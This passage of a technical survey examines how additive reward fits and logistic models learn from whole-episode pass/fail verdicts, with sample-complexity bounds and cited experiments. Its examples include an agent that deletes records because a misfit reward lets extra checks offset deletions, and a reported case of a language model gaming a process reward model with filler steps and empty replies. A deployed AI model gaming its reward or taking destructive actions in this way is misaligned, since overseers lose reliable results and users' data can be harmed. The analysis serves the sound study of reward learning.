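Supporters of additive fits can reply that the new sessions will all fail and the next fit will learn from them. To test this reply, suppose each check carries a penalty of 0.05, and the agent has time for one check in a clean session, or five in a session where it deletes a record. After each fit, the agent adopts the best-scoring behaviour, and the program adds a new batch of judged sessions to the old ones. All batches are the same size.

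| Fit | Value of a check | Value of a deletion | Best behaviour according to the fit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | −0.75 | Delete and make five checks | Fail |
| Second | 0.02 | −0.81 | Delete nothing and check nothing | Fail |
| Third | 0.06 | −0.45 | Delete nothing and make one check | Pass |

The second fit corrects the first mistake but causes another. Its data include many failures with five checks, so it assigns checks almost no value. The third fit produces the right behaviour. Keeping the old sessions is essential because the new batch contains only failed sessions with a deletion and five checks. A second fit to that batch alone couldn't separate the effect of the deletion from that of the checks.

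Refitting doesn't help with the lenient overseer if the agent always switches to the behaviour that the latest fit scores highest. Suppose each check costs 0.2 again, the program uses only recent sessions, and the agent does the opposite of what it intends 10% of the time. When the agent usually makes both checks, each appears to be worth only 0.1, because the other has usually secured the pass already. That is less than the cost of a check, so the agent stops checking. Each check then appears to be worth 0.9, so the agent goes back to making both.

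Smaller policy changes can avoid this cycle. If the agent starts by checking the first payment 60% of the time and the second 50%, and moves a little in the direction of each new fit, it ends up checking only the first. If it starts with equal probabilities, it gets stuck checking each payment 80% of the time. It then averages 0.64 after costs, compared with 0.8 when it checks only the first.

*RLAF* (2025) learns rewards from preferences that an automaton generates. Its static version fits the reward once, and its dynamic version refits the reward and updates the policy in turn until they converge. The paper proves that the method finds a nearly optimal policy for the true non-Markovian goal, but the proof assumes that the reward model is expressive enough, and an additive model of a holistic verdict does not meet that assumption.

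### Fitting the latent score instead

Part of the problem is that a straight line is a poor model of a pass-or-fail verdict. A designer can instead fit a sum of step rewards as the latent score and pass it through a logistic curve. The model can then match the strict and lenient overseers' verdicts as closely as desired. With a penalty of 0.2 per check, an agent that maximizes the predicted probability of a pass minus the penalty will correctly make one check for the lenient overseer. If it maximizes the latent score minus the penalty instead, each check again adds the same amount, so the agent makes both checks or neither.

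The logistic curve doesn't help with the economical overseer. On uniform data, the model still gives every session a pass probability of 0.5, because no increasing function of a sum can produce the exactly-one rule.

It also doesn't stop the agent from trading deletions for checks. When the data can be separated perfectly, as the eight sessions can, logistic regression with very weak regularisation approaches the solution with the widest margin between passes and failures. Here the latent score is proportional to

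−1 + 2 for each check − 4 for a deletion.

This score is positive for all three passing sessions and negative for all five failing ones. But a session with a deletion and five checks scores 5, while a clean session with one check scores only 1. Two extra checks now make up for a deletion, compared with three in the least-squares fit. The data show that two checks can't outweigh a deletion, but contain no evidence about five.

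### Experiments with scores that are not sums

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) introduces five tasks in which the score depends on something missing from the state. In four, an agent moves around a plane for 100 steps and observes only its own position. The fifth is a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft-landing task.

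Early and colleagues trained several networks by least squares to predict the score of a whole trajectory. The additive network gave each step a reward based only on the current state and action. The best of the others used an LSTM to carry memory between steps, so its step rewards could depend on that memory. The table shows the mean squared error on held-out trajectories.

| Task | What determines the score | Additive network | LSTM |
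|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Steps in a treasure zone, which cost a point each up to step 50 and earn one afterwards | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | Steps in a treasure zone that moves from side to side | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | Steps in the zone after collecting a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | Steps in the zone, worth more after time in a charging zone | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Lunar Lander | Landing, staying for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | 2.3 | 0.5 |

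The additive network was much worse in every task. The largest error was in Timer, but adding the step number to the state would make the scores in Timer and Moving exact sums. The other three tasks need a memory of what the agent has done.

The additive network predicted the rewards for individual steps better than the simpler LSTM in both Lunar Lander and Timer. In Lunar Lander, its error was 7.5, compared with 9.3 for the simpler LSTM and 7.4 for the best one. A model can therefore predict an episode's total reward well and still assign that reward to the wrong steps.

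Early and colleagues then trained agents on the LSTMs' rewards and let them observe the LSTMs' memory. With the best LSTM, these agents nearly matched agents given the true rewards and the missing information, and beat them in Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents with the true rewards but no memory did poorly. The experiment is strong evidence that a sum can predict such scores badly, but it included no agent trained on the additive network's rewards, so it doesn't show what behaviour those rewards would have produced.

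Programs supplied all the scores, and in the four simpler tasks some scores were swapped between trajectories to imitate careless overseers. Except for the step rewards in Timer, at least 30% of the scores had to be swapped before the best LSTM did as badly as the additive network with none swapped.

Tang and colleagues trained agents on additive fits. Their Composite Delayed Reward Transformer predicts a reward for each step from the steps so far, then adds up the rewards with weights that depend on the whole segment. They tested it on simulated walking, swimming and balancing tasks with 1,000-step episodes, where the agent received one score for each segment of 5 to 500 steps. The table shows results for Ant, a four-legged walker, with segments of 25 to 200 steps and three runs. In the table, 1 is the highest achievable score.

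| How the segment score combines step rewards | Randomized return decomposition | Transformer with equal weights | Transformer with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Sum of squares | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Square of the sum | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Mainly the largest rewards | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Each squared reward keeps the sign of the original reward, so a negative reward still lowers the score. The rows use different scales, so an agent that earned 57% of the maximum reward at every step would score 0.57 in the first row but 0.32 in the second and third.

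When the score was a plain sum, equal weights did as well as learned ones, which stayed close to 1. When the largest rewards dominated the score, the learned weights peaked at the steps with the highest rewards, but their advantage over equal weights (0.06) was smaller than the variation between runs.

A sum of squares is still a sum over steps, since each step contributes its own squared reward. Interactions between steps therefore can't explain why the learned weights did better in that row. The square of the sum is a better test because it includes interactions between steps, and learned weights more than doubled the score on it.

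Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding step rewards. The equal-weight transformer comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, and its step rewards may depend on neighbouring steps. Of the three methods in the table, only randomized return decomposition is a strictly additive fit. It also scored far below the other two on plain sums, so its low scores in the other rows may not come from additivity.

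### Adding up step scores in language-model training

A sum can also fail when the step scores come from people's judgments of individual steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used human labels of whether steps in mathematical reasoning were correct to train a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. They then used its scores to train language models in two ways, one using the sum of the remaining steps' scores and the other using the lowest.

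One wrong step usually spoils the answer, so a low score on any step is close to a veto. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5. The sum is 1.2, which makes the solution look good, but the minimum is −0.5. The sum can also keep growing as the model adds steps, while the minimum can't exceed the highest score for one step.

Training on the sum collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Cheng and colleagues trace the collapse to the opening steps, which only discuss how to solve the problem. The process reward model scored these steps higher than the solution steps, so the language model learned to produce such steps without ever solving the problem. Training on the minimum remained stable for more than 200 updates.

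The minimum didn't remove errors in the scores themselves. After 270 updates, the model learned to earn high scores with an irrelevant reply such as "Thank you." or with no reply at all. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems reduced this kind of exploitation, and the resulting model averaged 53.3%.

This result counts against adding up raw step scores, but not against methods such as RUDDER that keep each episode's total equal to its outcome, because extra thinking can't raise that total.

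### How much a wrong model can cost

Most methods that learn a reward from people fit a Markov reward, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that this will often be the wrong model. The paper does not establish how much an agent can lose when a Markov reward only approximates the task.

There is more theory about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behaviour. The learner needs a model of how people act on their rewards, and if that model is wrong, it looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour under the wrong model. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and when it meets the stricter condition of ranking all policies in the same order.

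One common model assumes Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better actions exponentially more often. A learner that uses it will find the optimal policies as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. But it is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if its sole mistake is about how strongly people favour better actions. Similarly, the strict overseer's additive fit identifies the best session but ranks a session with one check above a session with none, even though both fail.

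The model that assumes people always act optimally isn't robust to errors of any kind, and none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

These results are a reason for caution, but they don't apply directly to holistic verdicts, which violate two of their conditions. Skalse and Abate assume that a true reward for single transitions exists, and the 2022 definition of robustness also requires the data to be possible under the learner's model.

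A simple bound does apply. If the fit is within ε of the verdict on every possible trajectory, the policy that maximizes the fit has a pass rate at most 2ε below the best. The fit can undervalue the best policy by at most ε and overvalue the chosen one by at most ε. For the lenient overseer, ε is 0.25, so the agent can lose at most 0.5. (The same bound holds when both sides subtract the cost of checking, and the actual loss in the example was 0.2.)

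A fit with a small average error can still lead the agent to choose a failing trajectory. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million trajectories. If all are equally common and the fit gives one failing trajectory a score of 1.1, the mean squared error rises by only about a millionth. But the agent will choose that trajectory if no other scores as high.

### Testing the fit on held-out verdicts

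A designer can check for interactions by comparing two models on verdicts that neither has seen:

1. Set aside some of the judged episodes.
2. Fit an additive model to the rest, with a reward for each step.
3. Fit a second model that reads the whole trajectory in order.
4. Compare their errors on the episodes set aside.

The comparison is meaningful only if the additive model sees one step at a time, not the whole transcript so far.

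If the whole-trajectory model is clearly better than the additive one, the verdict probably isn't a sum of per-step rewards. If it isn't clearly better, the verdict may still not be a sum, because the larger model may have had too few verdicts to learn the interactions between steps. Random mistakes by the overseer also make the difference between the models harder to see. Without these mistakes, the mean squared error is 0.0625 for the best additive model and 0 for a perfect model. If the strict overseer reverses 12% of verdicts at random, the errors rise to 0.142 and 0.106.

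Additive fits with the same error can do different amounts of harm. On uniform data, the additive fit has a mean squared error of exactly 0.0625 for the strict overseer, the lenient overseer and the rule about checks and deletions. The agent behaves perfectly in the first case, wastes a check in the second and may delete records in the third.

Putting both models through a logistic curve avoids mistaking a curved response for an interaction. But it also brings the additive model's error on the eight deletion sessions close to zero, so the comparison would not reveal that the model lets two extra checks make up for a deletion. The held-out sessions come from the same policy as the training data and never contain more than two checks.

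The designer therefore also needs verdicts on the behaviour that the fit recommends. In the deletion example, the least-squares fit predicts a score of 1.00 for the new policy, but the overseer fails every session. Ten new verdicts would be enough to expose this mistake, but probably not enough to expose a policy that deletes a record in one session out of 1,000.

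## How many verdicts it takes to learn

A designer may need only ten verdicts to reject a bad policy, but learning a good one usually takes far more. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the episode is. How the overseer combines the steps into a verdict mostly determines whether a learner can learn from so little information.

### When the verdict is a noisy sum

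Ren and Xie study offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of judged trajectories and can't run new episodes. They begin with a favourable case, in which each step is worth between 0 and 1 point and the goal is a high average total. The learner gets one number per trajectory, which may be noisy but equals the total on average.

The data also have to cover what the best policy does. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all states, actions and steps, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that action in that state at the same step. If the best policy always takes an action that appears in half the data, C is 2.

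Their algorithm, OPAC, alternates between two operations. It looks for step rewards and value estimates that fit the data well but make the current policy look poor compared with the policy that collected the data. Then it shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values. This pessimism stops the learner from favouring an action just because the data contain little evidence about it. To get within ε points of the best average total, OPAC needs on the order of

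H⁴C/ε²

trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee assumes that the true step rewards are among the candidates and that the value estimates are flexible enough.

When an episode's verdict is the sum of its per-step rewards, fitted rewards that predict the data well also predict fairly well for other policies. If their root-mean-square error on the totals in the data is e, they predict the average total of any policy with coverage C to within e√(HC), where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps and C = 2, an error of 0.1 on the data means an error of at most about 0.63 for the new policy.

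Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² when C is a constant. They cite a lower bound of order H³/ε² for learners that see a reward at every step. They attribute the extra factor of H to compressing all the step rewards into one number.

The proof uses a chain of H states that the agent passes through in a fixed order. In each state it chooses between two actions, neither of which affects where it goes next. One action is worth (1+Δ)/2 points and the other (1−Δ)/2, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The actions in the data are chosen at random. Each trajectory's label is a kind of pass-or-fail verdict, equal to H with probability (total points)/H and 0 otherwise. With 20 steps, a trajectory worth 11 points is therefore labeled 20 in 55% of cases and 0 in the rest.

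A rough calculation shows why learning this way takes many episodes. Suppose the right action at a step adds Δ = 0.1 points to the total. The table shows how many random episodes the learner needs to estimate Δ with a standard error of 0.1.

| What the learner sees in a 20-step episode | Standard deviation | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy reward of 0 or 1 for each step | 0.5 | 100 |
| The sum of those 20 noisy rewards | 2.2 | 2,000 |
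| One label of 0 or 20 | 10 | 40,000 |

In this chain, learning from verdicts takes H² times as many episodes as learning from step rewards. Adding up the rewards contributes one factor of H, and turning the total into a pass-or-fail label contributes the other. The H³ bound for step rewards must come from harder environments.

The number of trajectories needed grows more slowly with episode length if the designer measures the loss as a fraction of the highest possible total. H⁴/ε² then becomes H²/ε², so doubling the length of the episode quadruples the number of trajectories. The lower bound is also better for showing how this number grows than for estimating the number itself. For 100-step episodes, the bound applies from 640,000 trajectories upwards, where it shows only that the loss is at least about 0.01 points out of 100.

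### When every step has to succeed

Ren and Xie use almost the same chain for the all-success verdict, under which an episode passes only if every step succeeds. The right actions now form a hidden string of H zeros and ones, and the agent passes if it enters the whole string correctly, like someone guessing a PIN.

With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 action strings. If only one passes, a random episode has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A failed episode rules out one string but doesn't show which steps were wrong, because an episode with 19 right actions gets the same verdict as one with none.

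The proof compares two possible strings. The data look identical under both unless one of the trajectories matches one of the strings, and n random trajectories include a match with probability at most n·2^(1−H). Without a match, the learner has no evidence about which string is right. If its policy favours the wrong action at even one step, it passes at most half the time. The expected loss in pass rate is therefore at least

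¼(1 − n·2^(1−H)).

For H = 20, this bound falls below 1/8 only after more than 262,144 trajectories. The learner actually needs more, because the proof considers only two strings at a time. With 262,144 trajectories, it would still fail about 78% of the time, because it can only guess until it sees a pass. It would need about 2.2 million to reduce that to 1/8. If the overseer marked each step as right or wrong, one trajectory would reveal the whole string.

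The problem is that the data lack the right combination of actions. The environment isn't the cause, since its transitions are deterministic, and neither is coverage of single steps, since each right action appears in half the data and C is 2. If the verdict were a sum of per-step rewards, the learner wouldn't need to see that combination, because it could work out the value of each action from different episodes.

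### Two coefficients for other verdicts

Some other verdicts allow efficient learning. Ren and Xie consider scores that a program can compute backwards from the last step. If Rₕ is the score from step h onwards and rₕ is the reward for that step, then

Rₕ = a(rₕ) Rₕ₊₁ + b(rₕ),

where a is between 0 and 1. A sum has a = 1 and b = r. The all-success verdict has a = r and b = 0, with a score of 1 after the last step. The at-least-one rule has a = 1 − r and b = r. This is the same form as a reward with a variable discount, which Bowling and colleagues allow in their version of the reward hypothesis.

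The score is a straight-line function of the later score, so a planner can replace the later score with its average and work backwards as usual. The exactly-one rule doesn't fit this form because a second check has to turn a pass into a fail, which would require a negative slope.

Having the right form isn't enough, as the all-success verdict shows. Ren and Xie therefore define two coefficients. The reward process coefficient measures how well the verdict hides differences between step rewards. For two candidate reward functions r and r′, it compares how much they differ at single steps with how much the resulting scores differ:

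Σₕ E[(rₕ − r′ₕ)²] / E[(R(τ;r) − R(τ;r′))²].

The averages are over the data, and the coefficient is the largest ratio over all pairs of candidates. For two hidden strings that differ at all 20 steps, the numerator is 20, but the verdicts differ on only two of about a million trajectories, so the ratio is about 10.5 million. If the overseer reported the number of right steps instead, the ratio would be 1.

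The Bellman inverse coefficient measures how much a Bellman update can shrink differences in reward. The update computes the value of an action from its reward and the estimated value of what follows. For a sum, a difference of 1 in the reward always changes the result by 1, so the coefficient is 1. For the all-success verdict, the update multiplies the step's success by the estimated chance that the remaining steps succeed. If that chance is 1%, a difference of 1 in the step's success changes the result by only 0.01. The coefficient uses squared differences, so in this case it is at least 10,000.

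Ren and Xie write the coefficients as κ_μ and χ_μ. (κ_μ is not the curvature constant κ of the logistic model.) With a version of OPAC for these scores, the loss is at most of the order of

V²L [√(κ_μH²C/n) + √(χ_μH⁴/n)],

where V is the highest possible score and L limits how quickly a and b change with the reward. If both coefficients grow only polynomially with H, so does the number of trajectories.

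A large κ_μ doesn't always mean a good policy is hard to find. Suppose the overseer passes an episode if at least one of the 20 actions matches the hidden string. κ_μ is again 10.5 million, but an agent acting at random fails only once in a million episodes. The coefficient measures how hard it is to recover the step rewards, which the agent may not need.

The designer also has to know a and b in advance. For the all-success verdict, the designer must know that the overseer requires every step to succeed, but need not know what counts as success. Ren and Xie acknowledge this limitation and say they haven't fully characterised which whole-episode objectives are learnable.

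### When the agent chooses its own episodes

An online learner, which runs its own episodes, does little better with the hidden string. It can avoid trying the same string twice, but it still needs about 524,000 episodes on average.

Noisy sums are again much easier. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs on the order of C_cov·d·H³/ε² episodes when the total lies between 0 and 1. Here d measures the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. The coverability, C_cov, is the coverage coefficient that the best possible dataset would have for every policy at once. It is never more than the number of states times the number of actions, which is 500 for a ledger with 100 screens and five actions. The episode bound is within a factor of about H of the bound for a similar algorithm that sees step rewards.

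The algorithm chooses its reward and value estimates together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high total reward. Chen and colleagues show that the seemingly simpler approach of fitting the rewards first and planning afterwards can fail permanently. In their example, the agent takes two steps, and only its choice between actions A and B at the second step matters.

| Candidate | Reward at step 1 | Reward for A | Reward for B | Total with A | Total with B |
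|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the agent has only tried B, both candidates fit its data perfectly. A program that picks the wrong one will keep choosing B, and the totals will keep matching its predictions. The joint method picks the true rewards because they predict a total of 0.40 from A, so it tries A. The loss here is only 0.01, and an agent that occasionally acted at random would also discover the mistake. But any additive fit that learns only from the behaviour it recommends has this weakness.

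Even when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, learning from the outcome alone can take exponentially more episodes than learning from the step rewards. Chen and colleagues prove this with episodes of only two steps. The agent picks from many directions in a d-dimensional space, only one of which is right. Each step's reward includes a term that depends on how close the chosen direction is to the right one, added at the first step and subtracted at the second. With step rewards, the agent can use this term to home in on the right direction in about d²/ε² episodes. In the total, the two terms cancel, so every wrong direction has an average outcome of 2/3, while the right one has 7/9.

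An agent that sees only the total has to try the directions one at a time, and their number grows exponentially with d. For d = 100, the construction allows about 640 million directions. This is consistent with the upper bound because every direction is a separate action and the coverability grows just as fast.

### Shorter segments

Du and colleagues study what a designer gains by splitting each episode into m equal segments and asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each. The logistic curve now applies to the hidden sum of each segment. If the reward for a step can be as large as r, their regret bound contains the factor

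exp(Hr/2m).

They also prove that every algorithm must incur nearly this factor in some environments once the number of episodes is large enough. In their example, the best action leads to a state that earns r at every later step, while the other actions lead to a state that earns slightly less. With 100 steps, an r of 0.5, and a second state that earns 1% less, the totals are about 50 and 49.5. The chance of a thumbs-down is below one in 10²¹ for either, so the overseer approves practically everything. If the episode is split into ten segments, each segment scores 5 or 4.95, and the overseer rejects 0.67% of the better segments and 0.70% of the others, a difference the learner can detect after enough verdicts.

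For these episodes, the factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰ with one segment, 148 with five, 12 with ten and 1.3 with 100. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few divisions of the episode. In their experiments, Du and colleagues used 100-step episodes in a small environment with nine states and five actions. Regret across 30,000 episodes fell rapidly as the number of segments increased.

Dividing an episode into segments makes much less difference if the overseer reports the sum for each segment. The learner gets more reports, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects roughly cancel when the learner estimates an episode's total. Du and colleagues' regret bounds for this case hardly depend on m. The bounds are loose enough to be compatible with the two-action chain, where step rewards needed 20 times fewer episodes than sums. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(SA),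 or about 6 for that chain, and 20 times fewer episodes corresponds to only about 4.5 times less regret.

The exponential factor also appears in Ren and Xie's bound for an overseer who compares two trajectories. They describe the bound as matching the one for noisy totals up to constants of the comparison model. If the preference is a logistic function of γ times the difference in totals, one of those constants is

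2(e^(γH) + 2 + e^(−γH))/γ².

With γ = 1 and episodes of H = 20 steps, the constant multiplies the number of trajectories by about 970 million. If γ shrinks in proportion to 1/H, so that longer episodes don't produce more one-sided preferences, the constant grows only as H².

### Why the logistic bound does not contradict the hidden string

Under the logistic model, Chatterji and colleagues' bound on regret grows as √N over N episodes. The bound also contains the curvature constant κ, which can grow exponentially with H, so it need not contradict the hidden-string example even though it looks polynomial in H. The following argument is a calculation from the definition of the logistic model, not a published theorem.

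Suppose the latent score is a sum over steps. The overseer passes an episode with no mistakes with probability at least 1 − δ, and an episode with one mistake with probability at most δ. Let

L = ln((1−δ)/δ).

The score is then at least L with no mistakes and at most −L with one, so a mistake at any step lowers it by at least 2L. An episode with H mistakes has a score of at most

−L − 2L(H−1) = −(2H−1)L.

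Since κ is at least e^|z| for every score z that can occur,

κ ≥ e^((2H−1)L) = ((1−δ)/δ)^(2H−1).

With pass rates of 88% and 12%, L is about 2. For 20 steps, κ is then at least e⁷⁸, or about 7 × 10³³. The regret bound contains √κ, which is nearly 10¹⁷, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number of episodes.

Learning is hard in this case, although a large κ doesn't always mean that learning is slow. An agent acting at random would pass only about one episode in 277,000, and an episode with five mistakes is almost as certain to fail as one with 15.

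Using different features removes one source of the large bound but adds another. If every possible string has its own feature, along with a constant, κ can stay below 1,000, but there are then more than a million features, and the bound grows steeply with their number.

The bound is polynomial in H if the limit B on the weights stays fixed as episodes get longer, but that assumes a much more forgiving overseer. With 20 equally important steps and scores between −2 and 2, a single mistake lowers the pass rate only from 88% to 86%, so the verdict is close to a noisy sum over the steps.

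### What makes learning cheaper

The hidden string makes it easy to compare other kinds of feedback. The table assumes 20 steps, an overseer who makes no mistakes, and an agent that chooses its own actions.

| What the overseer reports | Most episodes the agent needs to find the string |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole string is right | About a million |
| Whether each half is right | 1,024 |
| Whether each quarter is right | 32 |
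| Where the first mistake is | 20 |
| How many steps are right | 20 |
| Which steps are right | 1 |

Segments help so much because the agent can search them in parallel. Each quarter has only 32 possible strings, and every episode tests one of them in each quarter. This requires an overseer who can judge each segment separately. An overseer who wants exactly one check in the whole session, for example, can't tell whether a quarter with no checks is right.

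A graded score helps if it rises as the agent gets closer to a pass. With a count of correct steps, the agent can change one action at a time and see whether the count goes up. A five-point scale that gave the lowest grade to everything short of perfection would be no better than pass or fail. Partial credit, like Ma and colleagues' progress rewards, can also change the goal.

Some reports are useful only to an agent that can act on them. An agent that is told where its first mistake was can correct that step and continue from there. But in a fixed set of random trajectories, only about one in 524,000 gets far enough to reveal the whole string.

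Known structure reduces the number of possibilities before the agent starts. If the designer knows that the right action depends only on which of five screens the agent sees, there are 32 candidate strings instead of a million. A small reward machine has a similar effect for rules that depend on earlier steps.

The agent can also begin with behaviour that sometimes succeeds. In a deterministic environment, one successful demonstration solves the hidden-string problem, because the agent can copy it. Even an imperfect starting policy helps a lot. A policy that gets each of the 20 steps right 90% of the time passes 12% of episodes. Episodes with the right action at a given step pass 13.5% of the time, while those with the wrong action never pass, so the learner soon has evidence about every step.

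This is probably one reason Pu and colleagues could train language models on one outcome per episode. Their models had already learned a lot about using applications, so training didn't depend on finding a successful sequence by chance. Longer tasks bring the difficulty back. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would pass fewer than one in a billion episodes of 200 steps. At 99% per step, it would pass about 13% of them.
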